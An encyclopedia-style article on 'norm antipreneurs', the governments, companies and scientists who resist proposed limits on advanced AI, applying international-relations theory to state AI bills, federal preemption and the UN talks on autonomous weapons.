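# Norm antipreneurs: organised resistance to limits on advanced AI

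## Limits proposed for AI and who opposes them

Norm antipreneurs are actors who deliberately defend the normative status quo against a proposed new norm. The term comes from international relations, where Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, contrasted it with the better-known "norm entrepreneur", who promotes the new norm. In artificial intelligence (AI) politics, the antipreneurs include governments that refuse a treaty on autonomous weapons, companies that lobby against state safety laws, and some scientists who think the talk of catastrophe is mistaken. Proposals that did badly after such opposition are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that the opposition was the cause.

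### Norms and norm entrepreneurs

A norm is a shared standard of what actors of a given kind ought to do. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define it as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". *What Isn't a Norm?* (2019) reports that scholars in the field who define the word tend to use either that definition or one from 1996. The "ought" matters most because it separates a norm from a habit. If every AI company released its products on a Tuesday, that would be a habit, and it would become a norm once people thought worse of a company for choosing another day. A norm may or may not have legal force. "Developers of very powerful models should report serious accidents" is the same norm whether a statute requires the reports or the companies only promise them, although a statute would probably lead to more reports.

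Calling something a norm does not imply approval of it. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slavery also rested on norms, since slaveholders and many of their neighbours thought it appropriate. So a person who resists a new norm is not wrong by definition, and opponents of AI limits may have the better argument on some of them.

Norm entrepreneurs are people who get a new standard started. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He also promoted the first Geneva Convention, under which armies treat medics and the wounded as neutral. Commanders already regarded captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning.

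### The limits at stake

Most proposed limits on AI concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the frontier moves, legislators tend to define it by the amount of computation used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, and HB 286, a Utah state bill, both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

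Supporters of such rules usually cite catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, or existential risk, a narrower category that covers human extinction or a permanent loss of control. A legislator who finds talk of extinction absurd may still worry about an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. The case against autonomous weapons doesn't depend on either kind of risk. Human Rights Watch (2026) bases it mostly on unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable.

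Five limits are in dispute:

- A treaty on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention, would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the others.
- International safety commitments for frontier AI are promises that governments or companies make to one another, often at summits and often without legal force, about how they will build and test the most capable models.
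- Duties on developers would oblige companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities, publish safety plans, report incidents to an authority (within 15 days, in the Utah bill) and admit outside auditors.
- Restrictions on releasing model weights would stop developers from publishing the trained parameters of some models, or attach conditions, because anyone who downloads the parameters can run and modify the model and the developer cannot call it back.
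- A deliberate slowing of development would hold back the training or release of more capable systems, by agreement or by law, until safeguards catch up.

There are also milder versions of the last limit. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan from Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, under which the government could halt the deployment of a catastrophically risky model while the rest of the industry kept running. Some of the five limits would be far more burdensome than others for the people who have to obey them, which is one reason hardly anyone supports or opposes all five.

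### The opponents

Governments mostly want to keep their freedom to act. Russia, the United States and other leading developers of AI weapons want to remain free to build them, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A state that fears falling behind a rival can object to civilian rules for similar reasons. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the US and the UK declined to sign a statement on AI that more than 60 governments accepted, and the US vice president, JD Vance, attacked what he called "excessive regulation" by the European Union, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025).

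Even so, governments are selective. Dozens that voted for a general UN resolution on AI in the military domain did not vote for one on the risks of AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the general resolution passed in committee by 166 to 5, with five abstentions, and the nuclear one by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

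Companies and investors want to stay free to build and sell AI under a single, light set of rules. In the US, this has become a fight over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* describes Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) that supports candidates who favour a single national approach to AI regulation. Its backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. The industry is divided, however. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, pledged $20 million to a group on the opposing side.

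*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December 2026 panel where Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, agreed with a state legislator and a privacy advocate that AI needs more oversight. He said he wanted a harmonised national approach. Such general agreement commits the group to little, and when Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, the CCIA asked the governor to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bargaining over the FRONTIER Act may better show how much regulation companies would accept. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is rewriting it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Stricter states could still differ, so a company that objects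 to fifty inconsistent rulebooks would still have grounds for complaint. But the bargaining should help distinguish companies that accept strong national rules and oppose only the inconsistency from those that use the inconsistency to avoid strong rules altogether.

Accelerationists hold that AI development should go as fast as possible and that limits on it do harm. They want to preserve the pace itself, and they come closest to opposing limits in principle. Some are investors, whose sincere belief in speed is hard to separate from their financial stake in it.

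Open-weight advocates have a narrower concern. They want developers to stay free to publish model weights and everyone else to stay free to use them, so they oppose restrictions on release and rules that would hold developers responsible for what others do with a published model. Someone can consistently hold this view and support a ban on autonomous weapons.

Some scientists publicly dispute that advanced AI poses a catastrophic or existential risk. They want policy to stay focused on harms that people can already observe, and research to stay free of rules based on forecasts they consider unsound. Their position is compatible with measures such as audits for discrimination or liability for faulty products. Probably not all of them count as antipreneurs, since publishing a sceptical paper only disputes a premise, whereas taking it to a legislative hearing to stop a bill is a deliberate defence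 of the status quo.

Supporters of limits are selective too. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, opposes broad preemption, but Keith reports that Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

### Blunting and its rival explanations

"Blunting" here means a measurable loss to a proposed norm. Opponents can blunt a proposal in six ways: by keeping it off the agenda, denying it a mandate, weakening its text, making it voluntary, delaying it, or leaving it unenforced.

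A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have taken the subject off the agenda of fifty legislatures, but the US Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) show both a denied mandate and a delay. In November 2026, states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The result could yet be a voluntary text, because, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains, the expert group has still to recommend whether the instrument should bind anyone. Colorado is an example of weakened text. In May 2026, its governor signed a law built around notices to replace the state's 2024 AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained that the new law dropped many safety and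 testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Laws can also go unenforced. The US Justice Department has had orders since December 2025 to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and a judge who suspends such a law while the case runs would leave it on the books with no effect.

An observer can check each of these losses, or possible losses, against a document, but the cause is harder to establish. Proposals can also fail without organised opposition, because they are badly drafted, because they cost too much, because states distrust one another, or because few people wanted them.

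The Utah bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast concludes that the White House "helped stop" it. The timing is suggestive, and that may well be right, but some senators may have read the bill and agreed that its drafting could not be fixed. According to Keith, Fiefia withdrew the bill, which could mean that he gave in to the letter, had counted the votes, or wanted time to improve it. He plans to bring it back. Weak support seems the least likely explanation, since Fiefia went on to beat a sitting senator in the June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, though primary voters also consider many other things. Settling the question would require knowing how senators meant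 to vote before the letter arrived and what happened to similar bills in states that received no letter.

For weapons, rivalry between states is the obvious alternative to organised resistance as an explanation for the lack of a binding treaty. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, on the "prisoner's dilemma" that governments face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, but when both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had held back together. A government in that position would avoid a binding treaty even if nobody had organised against one. The two explanations overlap, however, because rivalry can block a treaty only if diplomats act on it. If the major military powers would have stayed outside the treaty anyway, blocking it in Geneva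 did less damage to the norm than it seems to have done.

Cost arguments also make it hard to separate a legislator's own judgment from the influence of lobbying. CCIA's chief economist estimated that Washington would save about $600 billion by the end of 2035 if Congress overrode the states' AI laws. A legislator who believed even a fraction of that could vote against a state law without being lobbied, but the estimate rests on the trade group's own assumptions, so the group would still have influenced the vote indirectly.

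New norms in general also often fail. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that many never win over enough states for others to follow, and the ones that succeed can be slow. It took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, though the Seneca Falls convention, an early landmark of the women's suffrage movement, was held in 1848. About forty-eight more states followed in the next twenty years. More than a decade of inconclusive talks about autonomous weapons is therefore not by itself a sign of sabotage.

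Loud resistance is not necessarily effective. The moratorium lost by 98 votes, and Connecticut's governor signed the law that CCIA had asked him to veto. Resistance can also strengthen the other side. Brad Carson, who helped launch the super PAC that campaigns for stricter oversight, described Leading the Future as "the forcing function" behind it, according to a Bloomberg article that the Los Angeles Times republished. The most effective resistance, however, might leave almost no evidence, if legislators expect a hard fight and never introduce the bill.

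### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence solves all these problems. Researchers can at least use theory to specify what to look for and what would count against the idea that resistance mattered. Negotiating records are the best place to see blunting, since they show who proposed a text, who objected and how the text changed. States' explanations matter as well as their votes. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that when the United States justified keeping land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised an emerging norm against them. Researchers still have to infer motives from this evidence.

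Speeches, manifestos and position papers show how opponents describe a limit, and comparing them over time can show whether a description spread from one group to another. They cannot show that it changed anyone's vote. Case studies of bills come closer to showing such influence because they can compare the dates of amendments with those of letters, hearings and veto threats, but the famous bills are not representative of all bills.

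Financial filings list amounts and recipients, but they do not show whether the money changed any votes. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future took as its model, backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000 in 2024. A donor could achieve a similar record by backing candidates who were already likely to win.

Surveys of scientists can show how common dissent about catastrophic risk is among experts, which helps show whether a quoted dissenter speaks for many colleagues or few. Survey experiments have the cleanest design for testing cause and effect. Researchers show randomly chosen groups of people different arguments and compare their answers, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the arguments. But these experiments measure respondents' opinions shortly after reading a paragraph, which is very different from measuring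 how a senator votes. Before-and-after comparisons examine actual political positions, for instance whether opponents softened after a serious AI accident, but other things change in the same months. A comparison of American positions in early and late 2026, for example, has to allow for the November elections, which gave the Democrats both houses of Congress.

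## The theory of norm antipreneurs and its fit with AI

International relations scholars long had a name for people who start norms but not for people who try to stop them. Bloomfield, in an article published online in 2015 and in print in 2016, thought this had distorted the research. Scholars mostly studied norms that had spread, since a change is easier to notice than a failed proposal. They tended to discuss resistance only in cases where it was eventually defeated, so readers could easily conclude that resisters usually lose.

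One of Bloomfield's examples is the "spiral model", which Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink published in 1999. In this model, activists and liberal states press a repressive government until it accepts human rights norms. The government can deny abuses, make concessions or crack down on its critics, but it never argues that they are wrong about the norm itself. Bloomfield accepts that the model describes many real cases, but a researcher who collects only those cases can't learn what makes resistance work.

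Some scholars had already studied resistance to new norms. Rodger Payne studied activists who sought global labour standards and largely failed because their opponents, mainly in developing countries, described the standards as protectionist and imposed on the South by the North. Redescribing a proposal to make it look like a different problem is called counter-framing. An AI company does the same when it describes a safety rule as overregulation.

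### Roles and defensive advantages

Bloomfield places actors on a spectrum with four roles. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require AI developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The bill's sponsor is a norm entrepreneur. A group that also wants change, but would rather make developers pay for any damage, is a competitor entrepreneur. A company that accepts a duty to publish safety plans but fights the tests is a creative resister, because it mainly defends the status quo but accepts some change. An antipreneur opposes the bill in any form. The two ends of the spectrum are ideal types, and most real actors probably fall between them.

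The four roles don't fit every state. *Normative resistance to responsibility to protect in times of emerging multipolarity* (2018) applies them to the principle that states must protect their people from mass atrocities and that other states may act when they fail. It classes Russia as an antipreneur, but Brazil matches none of the roles, so the article adds a fifth, the "contesting entrepreneur". If a new role can always be added for a state that doesn't fit, the spectrum is useful for description but can't predict much.

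Bloomfield's more ambitious claim is that defenders have an advantage. An entrepreneur has to win attention, then a mandate to negotiate, then an agreed text, then ratification and enforcement, while a defender can block the proposal at any one of these stages. If a proposal had an 80 percent chance at each of five independent stages, its chance of surviving all five would be about one in three. But Bloomfield adds that the status quo has to be entrenched, so nobody has a defender's advantage where no rule or practice has settled.

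Whaling shows that entrepreneurs and antipreneurs can swap positions. The whaling convention of 1946 treated commercial whaling as a legitimate industry that needed management, and campaigners against whaling were the entrepreneurs. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Bloomfield treats that vote as the end of one cycle and the start of another, in which the former campaigners defend the ban and the whaling states try to overturn it. The whalers had been the defenders in the first cycle and lost. His tentative explanation is that the anti-whaling states had more diplomatic and economic power, since every whaling state except Japan was fairly small.

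Powerful opponents don't always win either. The United States, China, Russia and India all opposed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel land mines, but a large majority of states joined it anyway. Bloomfield notes that the objectors now mostly follow the treaty, especially by not selling mines. He later edited a collection of case studies with Shirley Scott, and one of its questions is which side usually has the greater advantage.

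### Three ways to resist

Bloomfield said more about who resists than how. Bower and Lantis (2023) tried to fill that gap in *Contesting the heavens* by describing three strategies of resistance, which actors usually combine.

An actor who uses the rhetorical strategy argues against the new norm, often by first denying that there is a problem to solve. If denial stops working, the actor can dispute the solution by saying that the definitions are vague, that nobody could verify compliance, or that the sponsors have ulterior motives. Another tactic, decoupling, is to separate a proposal from a norm that people already accept. For example, if campaigners link a ban on autonomous weapons to the existing duty to spare civilians, an opponent could reply that the duty already covers these weapons and no new treaty is needed. An antipreneur can also criticise a draft in vague terms, without saying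 what would fix it, so that the sponsors don't know what to change.

Bower and Lantis expect such arguments to work only if they are broadly plausible and take a form that diplomats accept. They also say the aim is to deny a proposal political support, not to persuade anyone or improve the proposal. This aim is hard to observe because a sincere critic and a spoiler can use the same words.

The procedural strategy relies on a forum's rules. Under a consensus rule, a proposal fails if any participating state formally objects. If each of 100 states independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, the text would have only about a 37 percent chance of being adopted. This figure is only an illustration, since real states bargain and copy one another. Opponents can also insist on a body with few members, refuse to move the talks to a body that votes by majority, or use up time with objections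 and rights of reply. A weak state can use a consensus rule as well as a strong one can. In the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, an objector can do little more than vote no.

In the behavioural strategy, an actor resists a norm through public action. The confrontational version is overt non-conformance, in which the actor does what the norm would forbid before the norm exists. A state that fields a weapon while others debate a ban signals its opposition and also leaves them with an arsenal to dismantle. The milder version is a defensive concession, a modest or voluntary measure offered to head off a stronger one. Bower and Lantis think this strategy works best when both the existing norm and the proposed one are fairly clear. They count an act as part of the strategy only if the actor acknowledges it publicly, because a secret violation can't signal opposition to other states.

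That requirement excludes some apparent examples. In 2014, shortly before a UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, the political scientist Charli Carpenter wrote a post on the blog Duck of Minerva about a magazine report that Russia would deploy fully autonomous armed robots to guard missile bases. She wondered whether Russia was playing the "anti-preneur", a word she had found in the title of a conference working group. She then updated the post, because neither the magazine nor its sources quoted a Russian official saying that the robots would fire without a human operator. Without such a statement, Bower and Lantis would have no grounds for calling the deployment antipreneurship.

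### US resistance to rules on space weapons

Bower and Lantis developed the three strategies by studying American diplomacy since 2000. They read every US statement on space weapons in the main UN bodies that discuss the subject, along with some of the Chinese and Russian ones. The status quo was permissive. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space and all weapons on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. The US relied on satellites more than any other state and wanted to keep its freedom of action, including the freedom to develop missile defences.

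In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the US would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. China and Russia feared that the US would next put interceptors in orbit. In 2002 they submitted a working paper to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, proposing a treaty against placing any weapons in orbit. The US denied that there was a problem, saying, "There is simply no problem in outer space for arms control to solve." US diplomats also persuaded the other delegations to accept a work programme that gave priority to a treaty on material for nuclear weapons and left space as a topic for discussion, with no mandate to negotiate. China and Russia nevertheless produced a series of more detailed papers between 2004 and 2006, so the early resistance may even have improved the proposal.

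Denial became harder after January 2007, when China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and left more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris. In February 2008 the US shot down a failing spy satellite and said it was protecting people from the toxic fuel on board. Many analysts saw this as a show of force. Bower and Lantis still don't count it as behavioural antipreneurship, because American officials never publicly linked it to their objections to arms control.

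When China and Russia introduced a full draft treaty in 2008, the US shifted from disputing that there was a problem to objecting to the proposed solution. It argued that nobody could define a space weapon, since so much civilian technology also has military uses. It also said the draft ignored ground-based weapons, allowed states to develop and store space weapons on Earth, and left the right of self-defence unclear. Some of these objections were reasonable. The treaty would have favoured China, because it covered interceptors in orbit but not the kind of missile China had just tested.

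The case for calling the US an antipreneur depends more on how it responded to attempts to address its complaints. The US criticised the draft for lacking binding verification, said that verification was unrealistic, and rejected an offer to negotiate verification later. The Obama administration was friendlier in tone and dropped the claim that there was no arms race in space, but it still refused a negotiating mandate. When China and Russia revised the draft in 2014, they acknowledged many of the American complaints and suggested that negotiators could resolve them. The US did not change its position or propose any amendments.

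However, China and Russia never took the treaty to a forum where a majority could have adopted it. The consensus rule gave them a veto too, and they wanted to keep it. American resistance explains why the Conference on Disarmament didn't negotiate the treaty, but it doesn't fully explain why nobody negotiated it elsewhere.

The third episode overlaps with the second. In the last years of the Bush administration, US officials began to support voluntary transparency and confidence-building measures as an alternative to a treaty. The US voted against the annual UN resolution on these measures from 2005 to 2008, abstained for two years, voted in favour from 2011 to 2017, and voted against it again from 2018 to 2020, when the Trump administration objected that the text linked voluntary measures to treaty talks. The US also voted against setting up an expert group on a binding treaty, took part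 in the group anyway, and blocked its final report. In April 2022 the Biden administration promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. The US had not carried out such a test since 2008.

Bower and Lantis interpret this support as a defensive concession. This is the weakest part of their argument, because if opposition and support both count as antipreneurship, very little American conduct could count against the theory. They say it would count against the theory if the US endorsed another state's initiative or proposed its own norm to change the status quo, and they concede that the recent steps could be read that way. US officials did keep presenting voluntary measures as a replacement for the treaty, and they insisted on a consensus rule for the working group that would discuss them, which favours Bower and Lantis's reading. But a government that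 sincerely thought a treaty was unverifiable and a testing pledge was feasible might have behaved in much the same way.

### Rival accounts of resistance

Scholars who study contestation, such as Antje Wiener, would see the dispute as an argument over what a norm should mean, in which the parties accept that something new is needed and the norm changes as they argue. They would expect an opponent to propose amendments and soften when the sponsors accept them, whereas an antipreneur finds new objections or repeats the old ones. The American reaction to the 2014 draft fits antipreneurship better, though the US never had to respond to a text that fully met its demands, because China and Russia only acknowledged the main complaints and offered to negotiate over them.

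Clifford Bob's *The Global Right Wing and the Clash of World Politics* (2012) describes global politics as a contest between rival networks of activists, each promoting its own cause and trying to defeat the other's. On this view, calling one side entrepreneurs and the other resisters is misleading, since both want the world to adopt their values. Bob's account fits an opponent better if it has a positive programme that it would keep pursuing after the disputed proposal has been defeated or dropped. For example, a group might fight state AI laws and also campaign for a national right to build and use AI. If it loses interest in that right once the state laws are gone, it was probably defending the status quo.

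Norm sabotage differs from antipreneurship mainly in that it targets a norm that already exists. A saboteur undermines the norm from within, sometimes while claiming to respect it. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know whether states had accepted the norm before the resistance began. The distinction is not always clear. Carpenter used "anti-preneurship" loosely enough to include the Bush administration's attempt to reinterpret the ban on torture, which was an established norm. Under Bloomfield's definition, that attempt would be an attack on the status quo.

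Power politics is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Realists think that strong states avoid rules that would constrain them, and that the arguments these states give make little difference to the result. Bower and Lantis reply that the US could have blocked talks in the Conference on Disarmament without giving any reasons, yet it gave them for two decades. It also gave reasons at the Paris AI summit in 2025, when it could have just declined to sign. A realist could answer that giving reasons takes little effort. The space case can't settle this, because the main objector was also the strongest space power, so both accounts predict that it would get its way. A weak state using a consensus rule to stop a treaty the great powers wanted would be much better evidence for antipreneurship. If treaties failed whenever the great powers objected, whatever the rules of the forum, that would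 support the realist view.

### Is unconstrained AI development a norm?

An antipreneur needs a normative status quo to defend, and AI may not have one. Perhaps nobody has written the rules yet, and companies are just doing what the law doesn't forbid.

The space case suggests that a permission can be a status quo, since much of what the US defended was activity the 1967 treaty did not restrict. But states had negotiated that treaty and then argued about its meaning for decades, and Bower and Lantis expect resistance to succeed more often where institutions are dense. Among the proposed limits on AI, a treaty on autonomous weapons comes closest to these conditions. The law of armed conflict already applies to weapons in general, so a state that opposes a new treaty can say it is defending existing law.

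For commercial models, by contrast, the relevant norm is much older than AI. It is that people may build and sell a product unless a law forbids it. Many people, especially in the United States, would call that right and not just customary, which is enough to make it a norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's definition. The two sides disagree about whether it should extend to a product that might cause a catastrophe.

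Pratt (2019), in *From Norms to Normative Configurations*, argues that treating norms as separate units causes problems for scholars. For example, the American officials who defended "enhanced interrogation" claimed that their methods were not torture, rather than rejecting the ban on it. A scholar who calls this a violation of the norm has already taken a side in the dispute they are studying. Pratt prefers to study the practices that together make some conduct seem acceptable, particularly when those practices are changing quickly.

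That advice suits AI well. A government might support a ban on autonomous weapons and insist that its own weapon isn't autonomous because an operator can switch it off. Listing that government as simply for or against the norm would be misleading. For the same reason, "unconstrained development" is too broad to be useful. A researcher would learn more by asking who defends a particular practice, such as publishing model weights without permission.

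The practices also change while people argue about them. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, criticise standard models of how norms emerge for giving more weight to deliberation than to practice. Armed forces can change what counts as appropriate by using new weapons. When Carpenter asked about Russia's robots, the writer Mark Gubrud replied in the comments that the American Aegis and Patriot missile defences already had fully autonomous modes. A state that defends "the status quo" on autonomous weapons may therefore be defending an old rule while the weapons change. Similarly, a company that wants to keep the laws of 2022 for the models of 2026 resists legal change while favouring radical change in almost everything the law affects.

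Unconstrained development is probably best described as a norm that is well established in business and research but has little support from international institutions. If so, opponents of limits get most of their defensive advantage in AI politics from procedure, and they should do better where a single objector can block a text than where a majority decides. The cases so far fit this, but there are few of them. The consensus talks in Geneva have produced no mandate for a binding weapons treaty, while Connecticut's legislature and governor enacted an AI law that a major trade group opposed.

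### Withdrawn commitments

Some actors accept a limit and later abandon it. The Bush administration did something similar in 2001 when it decided to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, overturning a restraint that was in force. It also opposed new rules on weapons in orbit, which served the same military aim. Only this opposition was antipreneurship, because it defended a permissive status quo, so a single actor can hold two roles at once.

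Suppose an AI company promised not to release a model until outside experts had tested it, then dropped the promise. The company has returned to the status quo if no other company had made such a promise and nobody relied on it. But if most of the industry had kept similar promises for years, and people criticised those who broke them, the promise had become the status quo and the company is attacking it. A law that has passed but not yet taken effect is harder to classify. It changes what companies will have to do, and some will have started to prepare, but it may not have changed what anyone regards as normal.

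An actor's role can also change over time. Once its withdrawal has succeeded and others have followed, the looser practice becomes the new status quo, and the actor can defend it as an antipreneur.

### Firms and scientists

Bower and Lantis wrote about governments, but they list companies, advocacy coalitions and individuals among the actors who compete over norms. The earliest norm entrepreneurs in the literature were often private citizens, and there is no good reason in principle why antipreneurs can't be private actors too.

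Some of the strategies transfer from states to AI companies better than others. A company can argue as well as a state can, but it has no vote in Geneva or in a legislature. To use procedural strategies, it has to persuade someone who does have a vote, ask a governor for a veto, or go to court.

Companies also resist in ways that the three strategies do not cover. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes in which people challenged the companies and public bodies responsible for AI systems, and found six kinds of response. Two resemble the diplomatic tactics: denying or playing down the harm, and making strategic concessions or delaying. The other four are denying responsibility, justifying the algorithm, restricting people's ability to contest it, and avoiding scrutiny through opacity. Bower and Lantis study public resistance, whereas opacity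 hides what companies do, so a researcher who read only companies' public statements would miss some of their resistance.

Pi and colleagues selected well-documented, high-impact cases, so their study can't show how common any of these responses is. Most of the disputes also concerned particular systems and decisions. A company that denies its chatbot harmed a customer is defending itself. It becomes an antipreneur only if it also resists a proposed standard for chatbots in general.

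Scientists are harder to classify. Bower and Lantis think rhetorical antipreneurs aren't trying to improve anyone's information, but most scientists who dispute catastrophic risk would say they are trying to do just that. When their motives are unclear, their conduct may help to classify them. A scientist who says what evidence would change her mind, and changes it when that evidence arrives, is taking part in research. If she also testifies against a bill, Bloomfield's broader definition would still make her an antipreneur, even if she is sincere. It seems better to accept that result than to make the label depend on bad faith, which outsiders can rarely prove.

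### Classifying an actor

These distinctions reduce to five steps:

1. Name the proposed norm and the date, because the same actor can play a different role in another dispute or another year.
2. Describe the rule and the practice just before the proposal, and check whether people criticised those who departed from them.
3. Look for a deliberate act against the proposal, such as a vote, a letter, a lawsuit or testimony. A sceptical opinion is not enough.
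4. Find out what changes the actor would accept, and whether its position moved when the sponsors offered them.
5. Check whether the actor is promoting a new norm of its own.

An actor that opposes every version of a proposed norm is an antipreneur. One that accepts part of it is a creative resister, and one that wants a different new norm is a competitor entrepreneur. An actor that opposes a norm already in force is challenging the status quo and belongs at the other end of the spectrum.

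The White House called a bill by Utah legislator Doug Fiefia unfixable, which ruled out amendments. On that bill, the White House was a norm antipreneur and Fiefia was a norm entrepreneur.

They switch roles on preemption. American states have long been free to pass their own technology laws. The White House is trying to change that for AI, so it is the entrepreneur. Fiefia defends the existing arrangement but makes an exception for catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he is a creative resister. A legislator who rejected any federal override would be an antipreneur, even if she wanted the strictest AI laws in the country.

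## Negotiating records on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The convention dates from 1980, has 128 parties and works through separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons. Because the talks have lasted so long, researchers can compare what the sponsors of a treaty asked for with what the parties adopted, and can often see who objected during the negotiations.

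### How the CCW decides

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, without voting. A government that dislikes a text can block it by objecting or let it pass by staying silent, so any deal is likely to reflect the lowest common denominator, as the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times points out.

The consensus rule covers procedure as well as treaties. The parties need consensus to adopt an agenda, approve a meeting's report and renew an expert group's mandate, which sets out what the group may work on and for how long. A government that doesn't want a treaty therefore rarely has to veto one, because it can refuse a mandate to negotiate years before anyone has written a draft.

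Both sides have this veto, but it helps the defenders of existing law more. If the parties can't agree on a new mandate, the old one expires, the talks stop and the law stays as it is. Supporters of a treaty can also refuse a weak mandate, but they would then lose the talks.

Objections also use up scarce meeting time. From 2024 to 2026 the expert group on autonomous weapons met formally for ten days a year. A day of UN meetings usually has about six hours of speaking time, so each of the 128 parties had, on average, less than an hour and a half over three years. In November 2025 the parties cut their annual meeting from three days to one, according to *CCW meets under shortened format* by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. In a longer account, the group reported that the meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate. This left governments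 little opportunity to explain their positions in public a year before the main decision, though a short meeting isn't proof of obstruction.

### From informal meetings to a draft text

The parties began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They set up a formal expert group open to every party at the Fifth Review Conference in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Review conferences take place every five years and can start work on a new protocol, so campaigners tend to focus on them.

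A week of talks on autonomous weapons ended in the early hours of 1 September 2018 with a recommendation for more non-binding talks. Afterwards, Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign for a ban, named Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents of formal negotiations. Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"* reports that her campaign counted 26 countries that wanted a complete ban.

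In 2019 the parties adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans stay responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should check whether a new weapon is lawful. Campaigners could cite the principle on human responsibility, while opponents of a treaty could cite the one on existing law.

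The Sixth Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021, according to the *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). For the first time, a majority of the then 125 parties said they wanted curbs on these weapons. The United States and Russia were prominent among the opponents, and the conference ended with a vague statement about considering measures acceptable to all, The Seattle Times reported in *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*.

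At a meeting from 15 to 17 November 2023, recalled in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), the parties gave the expert group the stronger task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate and that the parties wanted the work finished by the end of 2025 if possible. Leaving the instrument's nature open made the deal possible, because supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft while opponents had agreed only to a list.

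Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with a warning that no part has consensus until every part does. Negotiators often use this condition because it lets a government make a provisional concession without losing its bargaining position. It also means that a paragraph that seemed settled for two years can be disputed again in the last week. Reaching Critical Will reported that participants at a consultation in January 2026 complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was already missing.

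### The expert group's report of September 2026

The group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the last day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that most countries at the meeting supported the draft. However, according to two diplomatic sources, the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat told her that the American position had hardened over six months. Washington had formally asked at least six countries to back its view of the text. One diplomat saw these requests as a sign that the US was trying to reach consensus, so they don't necessarily count as obstruction.

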